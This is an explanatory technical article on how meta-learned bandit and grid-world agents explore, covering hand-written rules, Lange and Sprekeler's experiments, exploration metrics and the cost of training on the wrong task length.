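# How meta-learned exploration strategies fail when the task changes

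## Background: agents that learn how to explore

A two-armed bandit is a decision problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which pays out with an unknown probability. The options are called arms, and choosing one is called pulling it, as on a slot machine. If the left arm has paid on three of its first four pulls and the right arm on one of its first two, the left arm looks better, but two pulls are little evidence about the right one. Pulling the right arm again probably means a little less reward now, but it may show that the right arm is worth pulling for the rest of the task. When the agent should settle on one arm depends on how many pulls remain, how far apart the arms' payout probabilities tend to be, and whether a result on one arm carries information about the other.

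Statisticians and computer scientists have written rules for this choice by hand since the 1930s. Researchers have also trained neural networks to find a rule, mostly since 2016, by running each network through thousands of related tasks and adjusting its numerical weights so that it collects more reward. After training, the weights no longer change, but the network, now called a meta-learned agent, still learns within each new task. Its way of exploring suits the tasks it trained on, but it explores the same way on other tasks, where that can be a serious mistake.

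### Horizon, regret and schedule

A bandit can have any number of arms, each with its own unknown distribution of rewards. The horizon, $T$, is the number of actions the agent may take in one task (some papers call it the lifetime). Regret is the expected reward that the agent loses over the task by not always choosing the best arm. If arm $a$ pays $\mu_a$ on average, the best arm pays $\mu^*$, and the agent pulls arm $a_t$ at step $t$, then

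$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right).$$

If two arms give rewards of 0.75 and 0.25, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret, so ten such pulls add 5 regardless of when they happen. Regret therefore doesn't capture the exploration schedule, which is how often, when and in what order the agent tries options other than the one that looks best so far. Over 100 pulls, one agent might try the worse arm ten times at the start and then settle on the better one, while another tries the worse arm on every tenth pull. Both have a regret of 5, so their scores at that point can't distinguish them. If the task is extended to 1,000 pulls, the first agent still has a regret of 5, while the second has 50.

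An agent that never explores can do badly even on easy problems. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a bandit problem with three arms that succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A greedy agent starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each arm and always pulls the one with the highest estimate. If it begins with the worst arm and succeeds twice, it stays there. Its estimate for that arm moves towards the true 0.7, which is still above the 0.5 it holds for the two arms it hasn't tried. Adding a fixed share of random pulls lets the agent escape but wastes pulls, because the random ones go to clearly bad arms as often as to promising ones.

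### Three rules written by hand

Upper-confidence-bound algorithms, or UCB, give each arm a score and pull the arm with the highest. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, write the score as

$$\hat\mu_i+c\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average so far, $n_i$ the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $c$ a constant that the designer picks. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty; it shrinks as the agent pulls the arm and creeps up while the agent neglects it, so the agent never drops an arm for good. In its standard form the rule takes for granted that each arm has to be learned separately, that payouts hold still, and that the task is long enough to repay the exploring.

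Regret can depend heavily on the constant $c$. In one simulated recommendation problem with 1,000 items, Russo and colleagues measured a regret of about 1,223 with the standard $c=1$ and about 115 with the best value they tried, 0.05. When they changed only the algorithm's starting beliefs, the best value became zero, which makes the rule greedy. So a hand-written rule is fitted to its problem, as a learned one is, but its designer can read the constant and change it.

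Thompson sampling dates from 1933. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout rate, draws one plausible rate per arm, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The probability that it pulls an arm therefore equals the probability it assigns to that arm being the best. If one arm has averaged 0.6 over a thousand pulls, a second has averaged 0.4 over a thousand, and a third has averaged about 0.4 over a handful, the agent picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The method assumes that the starting distribution is sensible, that the agent has enough time to use what it finds, and that trying promising arms is a good way to learn which one is best.

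Russo and colleagues give a case against each of the last two. In the first, a gambler plays a machine with many arms while waiting for friends who may arrive at any moment. If he expects fewer plays than there are arms, he does better to stay with the best of the first few than to keep trying new ones. In the second, one of $k$ actions always gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An additional action gives $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the index of the winning action. Its reward is never more than a half, so it cannot be the best action, and Thompson sampling never selects it. But taking it once identifies the winner, whereas trying the others one by one takes about fifty attempts on average when $k$ is 100. An informative probe is an action that an agent takes for what it reveals about other actions, not for its own reward.

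The Gittins index handles an uncertain option by comparing it with a sure one. For each arm the agent asks how large a guaranteed payment would have to be before it would rather take the payment than go on with the arm; that amount is the arm's index, and the agent pulls the arm whose index is highest. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, illustrate it with closed boxes, each costing 1 to open, from which the agent may finally keep one prize. Box A holds 14 with probability one half and otherwise nothing; box B holds 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise nothing. An open box with 10 in it stands by as a fallback. The index $G$ of a box with prize $v$ and cost $c$ solves

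$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(v-G,\,0)\right]=c,$$

which gives 12 for A and 13 for B. The agent should therefore open B first, although A has the higher average prize and also the higher expected gain from a single opening. Starting with B is worth 11.4 and starting with A 11.3. The gap is small here, but in other instances of the problem it can be arbitrarily large.

For bandits, the index gives the best possible policy when the agent knows the distribution the arms come from, the arms are independent, and later rewards count for less. Scully and Terenin call the optimality result "rather fragile" outside this setting but argue that the index often remains a good guide there. The index is also laborious to compute, and Duan and colleagues had to use approximations when they compared it with their network.

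### Training a network to explore

All three rules come with assumptions that somebody wrote down. In meta-reinforcement learning, nobody writes the rule. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, and Duan and colleagues arrived at nearly the same procedure in the same month:

1. The training program draws a task from the training distribution, the set of tasks used in training with the probability of each.
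2. A recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next and so serves as a memory, plays the task. At every step it receives its last action and the reward that followed.
3. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights so as to raise the total reward per task.
4. The program clears the memory, draws a new task and starts again.
5. After many thousands of tasks, the researchers freeze the weights and test the network on tasks it has not met.

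The outer loop is the process that changes the weights across tasks. The inner learner is the learning that the trained network does within one task, using only its memory. In Duan and colleagues' version, one task can contain several attempts, such as two runs through the same maze. The program keeps the memory between attempts and clears it only when the task changes.

For their simplest bandit tasks, Wang and colleagues used a small network with 48 memory units and trained it on 20,000 tasks of 100 pulls each. They then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new tasks. The network received the number of the current pull as an input, and since every training task had the same length, it could tie its exploration to that number. When the researchers cut off the reward input, performance fell to chance, as one would expect if the network uses that input to learn within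 a task.

Written formally, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training distribution and $m\sim\mathcal{D}$ a task drawn from it. At step $t$ the agent has a history $H_t=(x_0,a_0,r_0,\dots,a_{t-1},r_{t-1},x_t)$ of observations, actions and rewards, and it chooses its next action as a function of the whole history, $a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid H_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The outer loop looks for the weights that maximise

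$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right].$$

The formula has no term for exploration, so trying an unfamiliar arm raises $J$ only if it leads to more reward later within the same $T$ steps, on average over the tasks in $\mathcal{D}$. Changing $T$, $\mathcal{D}$ or the sum itself can therefore change which strategy training rewards. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) describe a variant that leaves the first few attempts out of the sum, and point out that an agent can then learn to take more risks in those attempts.

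The outer loop also has to explore, typically by adding randomness to the network's choices during training. The inner learner doesn't have to explore the same way, and Wang and colleagues stress that the two procedures can be very different.

In a maze experiment by Duan and colleagues, an agent learned from experience while its weights were frozen. It had to find a target in a small maze and could then run the same maze again. In new mazes, its successful first runs took 52 steps on average, and its second runs took 39. Occasionally, it failed to retain the target's location and searched again. The new mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, so a change of task does not explain these lapses. The researchers attributed them to the outer-loop algorithm, which means that inadequate training can make an agent explore badly even when the task stays the same.

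### Why the strategy stays in force

Beck and colleagues describe the agent's situation as one in which the identity of the task is a hidden fact. An ideal agent starts from the training distribution as its prior belief and updates that belief by Bayes' rule as rewards come in:

$$p(m\mid H_t)\;\propto\;\mathcal{D}(m)\,p(H_t\mid m).$$

The weights are frozen, so new evidence changes the agent's belief but not $\mathcal{D}$, which training has built into the agent, or the function $\pi_\theta$ that turns a history into the next action.

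Suppose an agent trains on tasks in which one arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and only the side of the better arm varies. A win on the left arm triples the odds that left is better, and a loss divides them by three. Pulls of the right arm have the reverse effect. Both arms are equally informative, so the best strategy is to pull the arm more likely to be better and choose at random when the odds are even. Now suppose an agent that has learned this strategy faces a task in which the left arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the right arm with probability 0.9. If early luck puts the left arm ahead, the agent keeps pulling it, and on average wins outnumber losses by 20 in every 100 pulls. Twenty extra wins multiply the odds by $3^{20}$, about 3.5 billion, so the agent becomes practically certain that the reward probabilities are 0.75 for left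 and 0.25 for right. It cannot learn the true probabilities because it gave that pair zero probability at the start, and Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. In a long enough task, the agent settles permanently on the worse arm about one time in six.

A trained network does not have to contain a list of hypotheses. The outer loop pushes it towards acting like the ideal agent on histories that are common in the training tasks, but does little to constrain its behaviour on other histories. The calculation is therefore a prediction to test on a real network. A fixed rule can still produce different behaviour in different tasks, because if the training tasks differ in some respect, the rule can include a response to that difference. For example, Wang and colleagues' agent learned to update faster in tasks whose payouts changed faster. According to Beck and colleagues, meta-learning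 makes learning on new tasks faster but requires more training data and may reduce generality.

An exploration rule that worked well on the old tasks can fail in three ways when the new tasks differ in a respect that the rule ignores. The agent may explore too long if it learned the rule on long tasks and now has little time to use what it finds. It may stop exploring too soon if it learned on short tasks and now has enough time to benefit from a longer search. Or it may probe in a fixed pattern that suited only the old tasks, like a guest who looks for the spare key under the doormat of every house because that is where it always was at home.

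Writers on AI safety discuss such agents under the name of mesa-optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for cases where a training process, in searching for a model that does well on some task, finds one that is itself an optimizer. A learned learner resembles this, since an outer loop selects weights that then carry out a learning procedure no programmer wrote. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues named the work of Wang's and Duan's groups as the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. But they count a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans and scores them against an objective represented inside it. A network might explore well using a compact set of habits and no search, so good scores on bandits don't settle whether it has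 an objective of its own. The agent in the calculation above pursued reward throughout, and it failed because it had a false belief about the arms, not because it had a strange objective.

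## Comparing the agent's exploration with the best possible on its training tasks

An agent that never tries a certain arm will sometimes miss the best one, but ignoring that arm may still have earned the most reward on average if the training tasks were short or the arm was seldom any good. To judge whether ignoring it was a mistake, one needs the reference policy, the one with the highest average reward on the training distribution. For most tasks, nobody can compute this policy exactly. In *Learning Not to Learn* (2020; AAAI 2022), Lange and Sprekeler chose a bandit small enough that most of the calculation fits on a page, then trained networks on it.

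### One safe arm and one uncertain arm

In their bandit, one arm always gives a reward of 0. The other gives noisy rewards around a mean $\mu$, which is fixed within a task but varies between tasks. The program draws $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean $-1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and draws each reward from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_l$. A large $\sigma_p$ means tasks differ a lot, so the uncertain arm is often the better one. A large $\sigma_l$ means the agent needs many pulls to find out which kind of task it is in.

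The safe arm gives a reward of 0, while the uncertain arm gives $-1$ on average. The agent learns something about $\mu$ by pulling the uncertain arm, and if $\mu$ turns out to be positive, it can keep pulling that arm for the rest of the task. However, each exploratory pull leaves the agent one fewer pull in which to use what it has learned.

Without noise ($\sigma_l=0$), a single pull reveals $\mu$ exactly. The agent then earns $\mu$ on each remaining pull if $\mu$ is positive, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over tasks, that comes to

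$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu,0)]=\sigma_p\,\varphi(1/\sigma_p)-\Phi(-1/\sigma_p)$$

per remaining pull, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a point. For $\sigma_p=1$ this is $0.2420-0.1587=0.0833$. Exploring once is therefore worth

$$-1+(T-1)\times 0.0833.$$

In a task with 13 pulls, the total expected gain over the last twelve is slightly less than the 1 lost on the first, so exploring is worthwhile only from $T=14$. With $\sigma_p=3$, the expected gain per remaining pull rises to 0.763 and exploring is worthwhile from $T=3$. With $\sigma_p=0.5$, the gain falls to 0.0042 and exploring is worthwhile only if the task has at least 237 pulls.

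So an agent trained on 13-pull tasks with $\sigma_p=1$ should never pull the uncertain arm. In 16% of those tasks the uncertain arm is better, by about 0.53 a pull on average, and the agent takes the worse arm on every pull. This is still the best policy, because trying the uncertain arm to find those tasks would lose more reward overall than it gained. Individual tasks that went badly therefore can't show that an agent explores too little.

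### Noisy rewards

With noise, one pull no longer settles the matter. Lange and Sprekeler assume that the agent pulls the uncertain arm $n$ times and then settles on whichever arm has the higher estimate. If those pulls average $\bar r$, the estimate is a weighted mean of the starting belief and the data,

$$\hat\mu_n=\frac{-P_p+nP_l\,\bar r}{P_p+nP_l},\qquad P_p=\frac{1}{\sigma_p^2},\quad P_l=\frac{1}{\sigma_l^2}.$$

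To work out how often the agent will settle on the right arm, one needs to know how much this estimate varies when the agent faces the same $\mu$ again and again. Only $\bar r$ varies, with variance $\sigma_l^2/n$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_n\mid\mu)=\frac{nP_l}{(P_p+nP_l)^2}.$$

The paper's appendix gives the variance of the agent's estimate as $1/(P_p+nP_l)$. This appears to be a slip, because that expression is the posterior variance, which measures how unsure the agent is about $\mu$ after seeing the rewards. The two variances differ most when there are few data. If the agent has not pulled the arm, its estimate is always exactly $-1$, so the variance of the estimate is zero, but the printed expression gives $\sigma_p^2$. It is unclear whether the slip affected the published curves.

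Averaged over all values of $\mu$, the estimate follows a normal distribution with mean $-1$ and variance

$$s_n^2=\frac{n\sigma_p^4}{n\sigma_p^2+\sigma_l^2}.$$

The formula for the noise-free case then carries over with $s_n$ in place of $\sigma_p$, and the plan of exploring for $n$ pulls is worth

$$V(n)=-n+(T-n)\left[s_n\,\varphi(1/s_n)-\Phi(-1/s_n)\right].$$

Never exploring is worth 0. For $T=100$ and $\sigma_p=1$ the formula gives these values:

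| Reward noise $\sigma_l$ | No pulls | 1 pull | 2 pulls | 3 pulls | 4 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.25 | 6.16 | 5.08 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.49 | 2.27 | 2.17 | 1.68 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| 1.6 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.44 |

With a little noise, the best plan is to explore twice, and with somewhat more, three times. Between $\sigma_l=1.5$ and $\sigma_l=1.6$, the best number of exploratory pulls drops to zero without passing through one, because a single pull at that noise level gives up as much reward as before but reveals too little to act on. This threshold is higher for a longer task. With $\sigma_l=1.6$ and 200 pulls instead of 100, the best plan is to explore five times, and it is worth about 3.4.

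The row for 1.5 also shows how judging exploration one pull at a time can go wrong. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016) studies a rule that does this, the knowledge gradient. It scores an arm by its current mean plus the number of later pulls times the expected rise in the best mean after one more result, as if the next pull were the last chance to learn. For the noise-free bandit, this is the same sum that gave $T=14$. At a noise of 1.5, the rule rejects the uncertain arm because one pull is worth $-0.22$, even though three pulls would be worthwhile. The rule has a related weakness when arms' rewards have a lower limit. Edwards and colleagues prove that it then sometimes picks an arm that has both a lower mean than another arm and less left to learn about.

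Lange and Sprekeler call their solution Bayes-optimal, but it is only the best among plans that fix the number of exploratory pulls in advance. They justify this assumption by pointing out that a network can easily learn that the safe arm always pays 0. That explains why only the uncertain arm needs exploring, but not why the agent should fix the number of pulls. An agent that uses its results to decide when to stop can do better. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) describes the exact solution for one known and one unknown arm, which Bradt and colleagues found in 1956. The agent computes an index for the unknown arm from its current belief and the number of pulls left, keeps pulling that arm while the index exceeds the known arm's payment, and then switches permanently to the known arm.

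The difference is large near the border. In the last row of the table, every fixed plan does worse than never exploring, but an agent following a cruder rule than the exact one earns about 2.1 per task. It pulls the uncertain arm once. If the reward is negative, it takes the safe arm for the rest of the task. If the reward is positive, it pulls the uncertain arm five more times and then settles on the arm with the higher estimate. The agent stops exploring after one pull in 70% of tasks, so it makes the extra pulls only when the first result is promising. The true reference policy therefore still explores at noise levels where, according to the published theory, the agent should never explore. This policy also has a sharp border, since the agent either makes the first pull or doesn't, but the border lies at higher noise.

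### Larger problems

For a somewhat larger bandit, dynamic programming can find the reference policy by working backwards from the last pull. If each arm pays either 1 or 0, the agent only has to remember a tally of wins and losses for each arm. With one pull left, it should choose the arm with the highest expected reward. With two left, each choice is worth its expected reward plus the average value of the tallies it may lead to, which the previous step already calculated. Repeating this calculation back to the first pull gives the full policy.

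The exact optimum is hard to compute because there are so many possible tallies of wins and losses. Two arms and 70 pulls allow about 1.15 million, and five arms with the same number of pulls allow about 1.6 trillion. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) describes the exact solution as intractable in most cases. The usual substitute is a version of the Gittins index that accounts for how many pulls remain. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) compared this index with the exact optimum on tasks of up to 70 pulls with two win-or-lose arms, and found support for treating it as a good approximation. Lattimore points out that counterexamples show the index is not exactly optimal for tasks of fixed length, but his simulations with two arms also support its use.

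UCB is easier to run, but it is a poor reference policy when the agent knows how long the task is. As Lattimore notes, the Gittins index of an arm falls towards its average reward as the end approaches, because less time remains to use new information. UCB's bonus for an arm that isn't being pulled, by contrast, keeps growing. An agent that stops exploring before the end could therefore look too greedy compared with UCB, even when it is doing what its training tasks reward.

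The reference policy also has to maximise the same sum of rewards as the outer loop did. Lange and Sprekeler's training program discounted later rewards, with a discount factor that started at 0.4, so each reward counted 0.4 times as much as the one before it. All later rewards together then counted for at most two thirds as much as a single immediate reward. With this discounting, a perfectly informative pull with $\sigma_p=1$ is worth about $-0.94$ however long the task. By the end of training the factor had risen to 0.999, which made the sum close to the undiscounted one in the theory.

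### What the trained networks did

Lange and Sprekeler trained their networks using the method of Wang's and Duan's groups. Each network had 48 memory units and received a time signal as one of its inputs. Training ran for 30,000 tasks. They varied $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$ over a grid, repeated the grid for several task lengths, and mapped the exploration of 400 trained networks, averaging over five independent training runs and 100 test tasks.

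Exploratory pulls are hard to count because an agent may pull the uncertain arm to test it or because it already estimates that the arm is good. The researchers therefore tested the agent on tasks with $\sigma_p=0$, where the uncertain arm's mean is always exactly $-1$. Every pull of that arm sacrifices reward on these tasks, so they counted all such pulls as exploration.

The map had the two regions predicted by the published theory of fixed plans. Networks trained where tasks differed a lot and rewards were not too noisy explored first and then settled. Networks trained where tasks were alike or rewards were very noisy always took the safe arm. The border between the regions was sharp, and longer training tasks shifted it so that networks explored at higher noise levels. Task length had a similar effect in a small grid world. However, in the strip where a flexible plan is worthwhile but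 a fixed one is not, never exploring is consistent with the theory but still falls short of the best policy.

The researchers then trained 1,000 networks on 100-pull tasks at a setting just inside the border of the region where, in theory, the agent should explore. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. One group never pulled the uncertain arm, and the rest explored by widely varying amounts. At settings further from the border, all 1,000 networks adopted a similar strategy.

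Lange and Sprekeler attribute the split to two separate peaks in the reward that the outer loop optimizes. The table's row for a noise of 1.5 shows how such peaks arise. No pulls and three pulls yield nearly the same reward, but one pull yields less than either. A network that never explores gains nothing from a small step towards exploring, because it would lose reward on the pulls before it had learned to use the results. The steep discounting early in training may have pushed some networks further towards not exploring. Two networks with the same design, training tasks and training program can therefore end up with opposite strategies, and one of them falls short of the reference policy even on the tasks it trained on.

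The networks' memories also differed. The researchers recorded the activity of the memory units during a task and reduced it to its main directions of variation. In a network from the exploring region, activity changed during the first pulls and then settled into one of two patterns, which indicated which arm was better. In a network from the non-exploring region, activity settled into the same pattern whichever arm was better, and the network took the safe arm even in test tasks where the uncertain one gave more reward.

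This matters for diagnosis because a network of the second kind has no learned procedure that a longer task or clearer rewards could trigger. Its inputs include its rewards, but it never pulls the uncertain arm, so every reward it receives is 0.

### Measuring an agent's exploration

Regret is the usual measure, but it compares the agent with a policy that knows the best arm from the start, a standard that no learning agent can meet. In the bandit above, with 100 pulls and $\sigma_p=\sigma_l=1$, that policy would earn 8.33 per task on average. The best fixed plan earns 2.27, so its regret is 6.06, while an agent that never explores has a regret of 8.33. An agent should be judged by how much its regret exceeds that of the reference policy, averaged over the same tasks.

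Average regret also needs a long test before it separates good strategies from bad ones. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, ran three hand-written algorithms 1,000 times each on a bandit with five arms, of which the best paid with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. After 200 pulls they recorded the following, with reward rescaled so that always choosing a worse arm would earn 0 on average and always choosing the best arm would earn 1:

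| Algorithm | Median reward | Never chose the best arm in the second half | Greedy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.60 | 47% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.59 | 0% | 66% |
| UCB | 0.70 | 2% | 81% |

The greedy algorithm matches Thompson sampling on median reward, but in almost half of its runs it had stopped pulling the best arm by the halfway point. Those runs can't improve with more time, because an agent learns nothing new about an arm it doesn't pull. The remaining runs found the best arm early and gained enough reward to offset the others.

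The third column reports suffix failure. An episode has a suffix failure at step $t$ if the agent never picks the best arm from step $t$ to the end. Krishnamurthy and colleagues introduced it for testing language models, many of which turned out to fail in this way, because it shows up in tests too short and too few for differences in reward to be reliable. It has blind spots of its own:

- The measure takes no account of how much better the best arm is, so abandoning an arm that is better by 0.01 counts as much as abandoning one that is better by 0.5.
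- An agent that picks arms at random almost never has a suffix failure. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore also track how often an agent picks its least-chosen arm, which should fall over time if the agent is learning which arms to avoid.
- A suffix failure can be correct. In the 13-pull tasks with $\sigma_p=1$, the reference policy has one from the very first step in 16% of tasks.

The share of pulls that go to the best arm is easier to interpret, but an average of 50% could come from an agent that picks the best arm half the time in every task, or from one that always picks it in half the tasks and never in the others. These problems need different remedies, so the spread across tasks must be reported with the average. This share and the suffix failure rate can also rank agents differently. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested hand-written algorithms over 300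 pulls of a five-armed bandit with noisy rewards. An algorithm that made one choice in ten at random had no suffix failures at the points checked, while the greedy algorithm had them in 25% of episodes. But the greedy algorithm chose the best arm more often, 72% of the time against 68%, because it stopped trying other arms once it had found the best one.

The share of greedy choices is how often the agent takes the arm with the highest average so far. A high share may mean that the agent stopped exploring too soon, or that it has explored enough and is right to stop. In the same test by Chen and colleagues, 95% of UCB's choices were greedy, compared with 98% for the greedy algorithm, although UCB chose the best arm 81% of the time. The share also depends on the agent's history. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave UCB histories of 30 random pulls, its next choice was greedy in 84% of cases,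 compared with 55% for histories produced by Thompson sampling. A greedy share is therefore hard to interpret unless the agents being compared start from the same histories or play whole tasks of their own.

Lange and Sprekeler's count of exploratory pulls on probe tasks measures exploration most directly, because the right answer is known in advance. But $\mu$ is negative on those tasks, so the uncertain arm always gives poor results. An agent that gives up after one bad result and persists after a good one would explore little on them, but might explore much more where the arm looks promising. The count also can't distinguish a deliberate test from leftover randomness in the network's choices. Adding probe tasks with a positive $\mu$ would help with both problems, because an agent that learns from its pulls should stay with the arm when $\mu$ is positive and leave it when $\mu$ is negative.

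These measures are reliable only with enough episodes. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) uses suffix failure and the share of choices that go to the least-chosen arm, and warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from its 20 trials per method. An agent with no suffix failures in 20 episodes could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

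### Comparisons that a test needs

Suppose a network trains on noise-free tasks of 100 pulls with $\sigma_p=0.5$, learns never to explore, and is then tested on tasks with $\sigma_p=3$. It earns 0 on both the old and new tasks, so comparing its two scores doesn't reveal a failure. Someone who knew $\mu$ would earn 76.3 on the new tasks, but an agent that has to learn $\mu$ could not earn all of that. Working out what went wrong requires four comparisons.

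1. *The reference policy for the old tasks.* Here it never explores and also earns 0, so the network learned what training rewarded. If the network had fallen short of this policy on the old tasks, the fault would lie at least partly in its training, as with the lapses of memory in Duan and colleagues' mazes. Running the same policy on the new tasks shows how much loss to expect from an agent that fitted its old tasks perfectly.
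2. *The reference policy for the new tasks.* It pulls the uncertain arm once and earns 74.5. The network's real shortfall is therefore 74.5, and the other 1.8 is the price of finding out.
3. *A network of the same design that trained on the new tasks.* If it earned 70, say, then 70 of the shortfall would come from having trained on the old tasks. The remaining 4.5 would reflect the limits of the network or of the training algorithm, which no change to the old tasks would have cured.
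4. *Several networks that differ only in their random seed,* for each kind of training. Near a border like the one that Lange and Sprekeler found, a single network may belong to either group, and an average over both describes neither. They warn against pooling networks for this reason. If one network in five never explores, a test with five seeds has a 33% chance of missing that kind altogether.

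## Changing the length of the task

Information is worth more when an agent has more time left to use it, so the best exploration schedule depends on the time remaining. In the noise-free bandit with $\sigma_p=1$, trying the uncertain arm is worthwhile only if at least 14 pulls remain, counting the current one. In a 100-pull task, an agent that has not yet tried the uncertain arm should therefore still try it at pull 87 but not at pull 88, even though its knowledge of the arm has not changed.

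A trained network may read the number of the current pull from an input, as Wang and colleagues' network could, or count pulls in its memory. It may also not track the number of pulls at all. If every training task had the same length, the weights only need to encode whether exploring was worthwhile at that length. Such a network behaves the same way when the length changes.

### The cost of training on the wrong length

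Suppose one agent trains on 10-pull tasks and another on 100-pull tasks, and each learns the best policy for its own length. The short-trained agent never pulls the uncertain arm. The long-trained agent pulls it once and then settles on the better arm. Their expected rewards per task are:

| Agent | On 10-pull tasks | On 100-pull tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Short-trained | 0 | 0 |
| Long-trained | −0.25 | 7.25 |

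So the short-trained agent forgoes 7.25 on the longer tasks, while the long-trained agent loses only 0.25 on the shorter ones. An unnecessary test lowers the agent's reward only once, but an agent that misses the better arm loses reward on every pull, so its total loss grows with the length of the task.

The short-trained agent's mistake is also harder to spot, because the agent loses nothing in the 84% of 100-pull tasks where the safe arm is better. In the other 16%, it loses about 52.5 on average. A researcher who tried the agent on ten such tasks would have an 18% chance of seeing no mistake. The long-trained agent, by contrast, loses about 1.3 in 84% of the 10-pull tasks and gains about 5 in the rest.

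The asymmetry reverses when the two lengths are just on either side of the threshold. Between tasks of 5 and 20 pulls, for example, an agent loses 0.67 by exploring needlessly and 0.58 by failing to explore. In this bandit, the reversal occurs whenever the two lengths add up to 26 or less.

Noise can make moving to a shorter task more harmful than moving to a longer one, even across a much wider gap in length, because agents that train on long, noisy tasks explore for longer. With $\sigma_l=1.6$, making five exploratory pulls earns about 3.4 in a 200-pull task, but would take up half of a 10-pull task and lose about 4.8. A short-trained agent that moves to 200 pulls forgoes only the 3.4. The long-trained agent would lose less than 4.8 if it gave up after a bad first result, but in general, the more exploration a long task calls for, the more that exploration hurts in a short one.

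Exploration can also do damage that later rewards can't offset. Lange and Sprekeler mention robots that must adapt quickly after moving from simulation to the real world to avoid breaking. Training for a short horizon encourages fast adaptation, but they warn that it also biases the robot towards not learning, or towards exploring too little to find the best policy.

### A grid with three hidden goals

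Lange and Sprekeler also studied task length in a grid world, where exploring takes travel as well as choice. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a six-by-six grid and moves one square at a time. The grid contains three goals, which the agent cannot see:

| Goal | Reward | Possible locations |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Lowest | 1, the same in every task |
| Medium | Middle | 5, along the third row and column |
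| Large | Highest | 11, along the outermost row and column |

When the agent steps on a goal, it receives the reward and goes back to the start. The goals stay in the same place until the task ends, so once the agent has found a goal, it can return to collect its reward repeatedly.

The length of the task affects whether the agent can find the large goal and how often it can return. A walk along the far column and then the far row passes all eleven possible places for the large goal in 15 moves, if no other goal interrupts it. In a 10-step task, this search would find the goal in only six of the eleven places, and the agent could hardly ever return to it. In 20 steps, the search would always find the goal, but the agent would usually have time for only one more visit. In 50 steps, the agent could return at least four times.

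The trained networks differed along these lines:

- Those that trained on 10-step tasks walked to the small goal over and over and ignored the rest of the grid.
- With 20-step tasks, they searched the places where the medium goal could be.
- With 50-step tasks, they searched further out for the large goal and steered around squares that might hold a lesser one.

The researchers then ran the agents for 100 steps. The agents kept the strategies they had learned, so the agent trained on 10-step tasks went on collecting the small reward although it now had plenty of time to look for the large one. Agents trained on shorter tasks did worse at 100 steps. Lange and Sprekeler also tested various combinations of training and test lengths, averaging over five training runs and 500 test tasks. Reward per step fell as the difference between the two lengths grew, whether the test was longer or shorter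 than the training.

The agents that searched did keep track of time. After finding a good goal, they returned to it by a shorter route. Near the end of the 100-step runs, when too few steps remained for another trip, they switched to the small goal, which was easier to reach. They did this although their training tasks had lasted at most 50 steps. The time input ran from −1 to 1, and the researchers had probably rescaled it to fit the longer test. If so, the input indicated roughly how far through the task the agents were, but they still explored as if the task were short.

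### Beating a rule made for endless tasks

A hand-written rule can also suit the wrong length. Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017), in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, compared two meta-learned agents with the Gittins index. One was the recurrent network of Duan's group. The other, SNAIL, can look up individual earlier steps instead of relying on a running memory. With 50 win-or-lose arms, the average total rewards were:

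| Pulls | Gittins index | Recurrent network | SNAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| 500 | 463.7 | 438.9 | 442.6 |
| 1,000 | 944.1 | 847.4 | 889.8 |

Both networks beat the index on 10-pull tasks, but only by about 3 to 4% of the reward. Mishra and colleagues explain that the version of the index they used is optimal only as the task grows without limit, so a network can do better on a short task by exploiting sooner. The small loss from using a rule made for endless tasks on a short one fits the asymmetry in the noise-free bandit.

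In the last row, SNAIL earns 54 less than the index at 1,000 pulls, even though it trained on tasks of that length. Long tasks are harder to train on. So if an agent trained on 100-pull tasks did badly at 1,000 pulls, training on the longer tasks might not have removed all of its shortfall.

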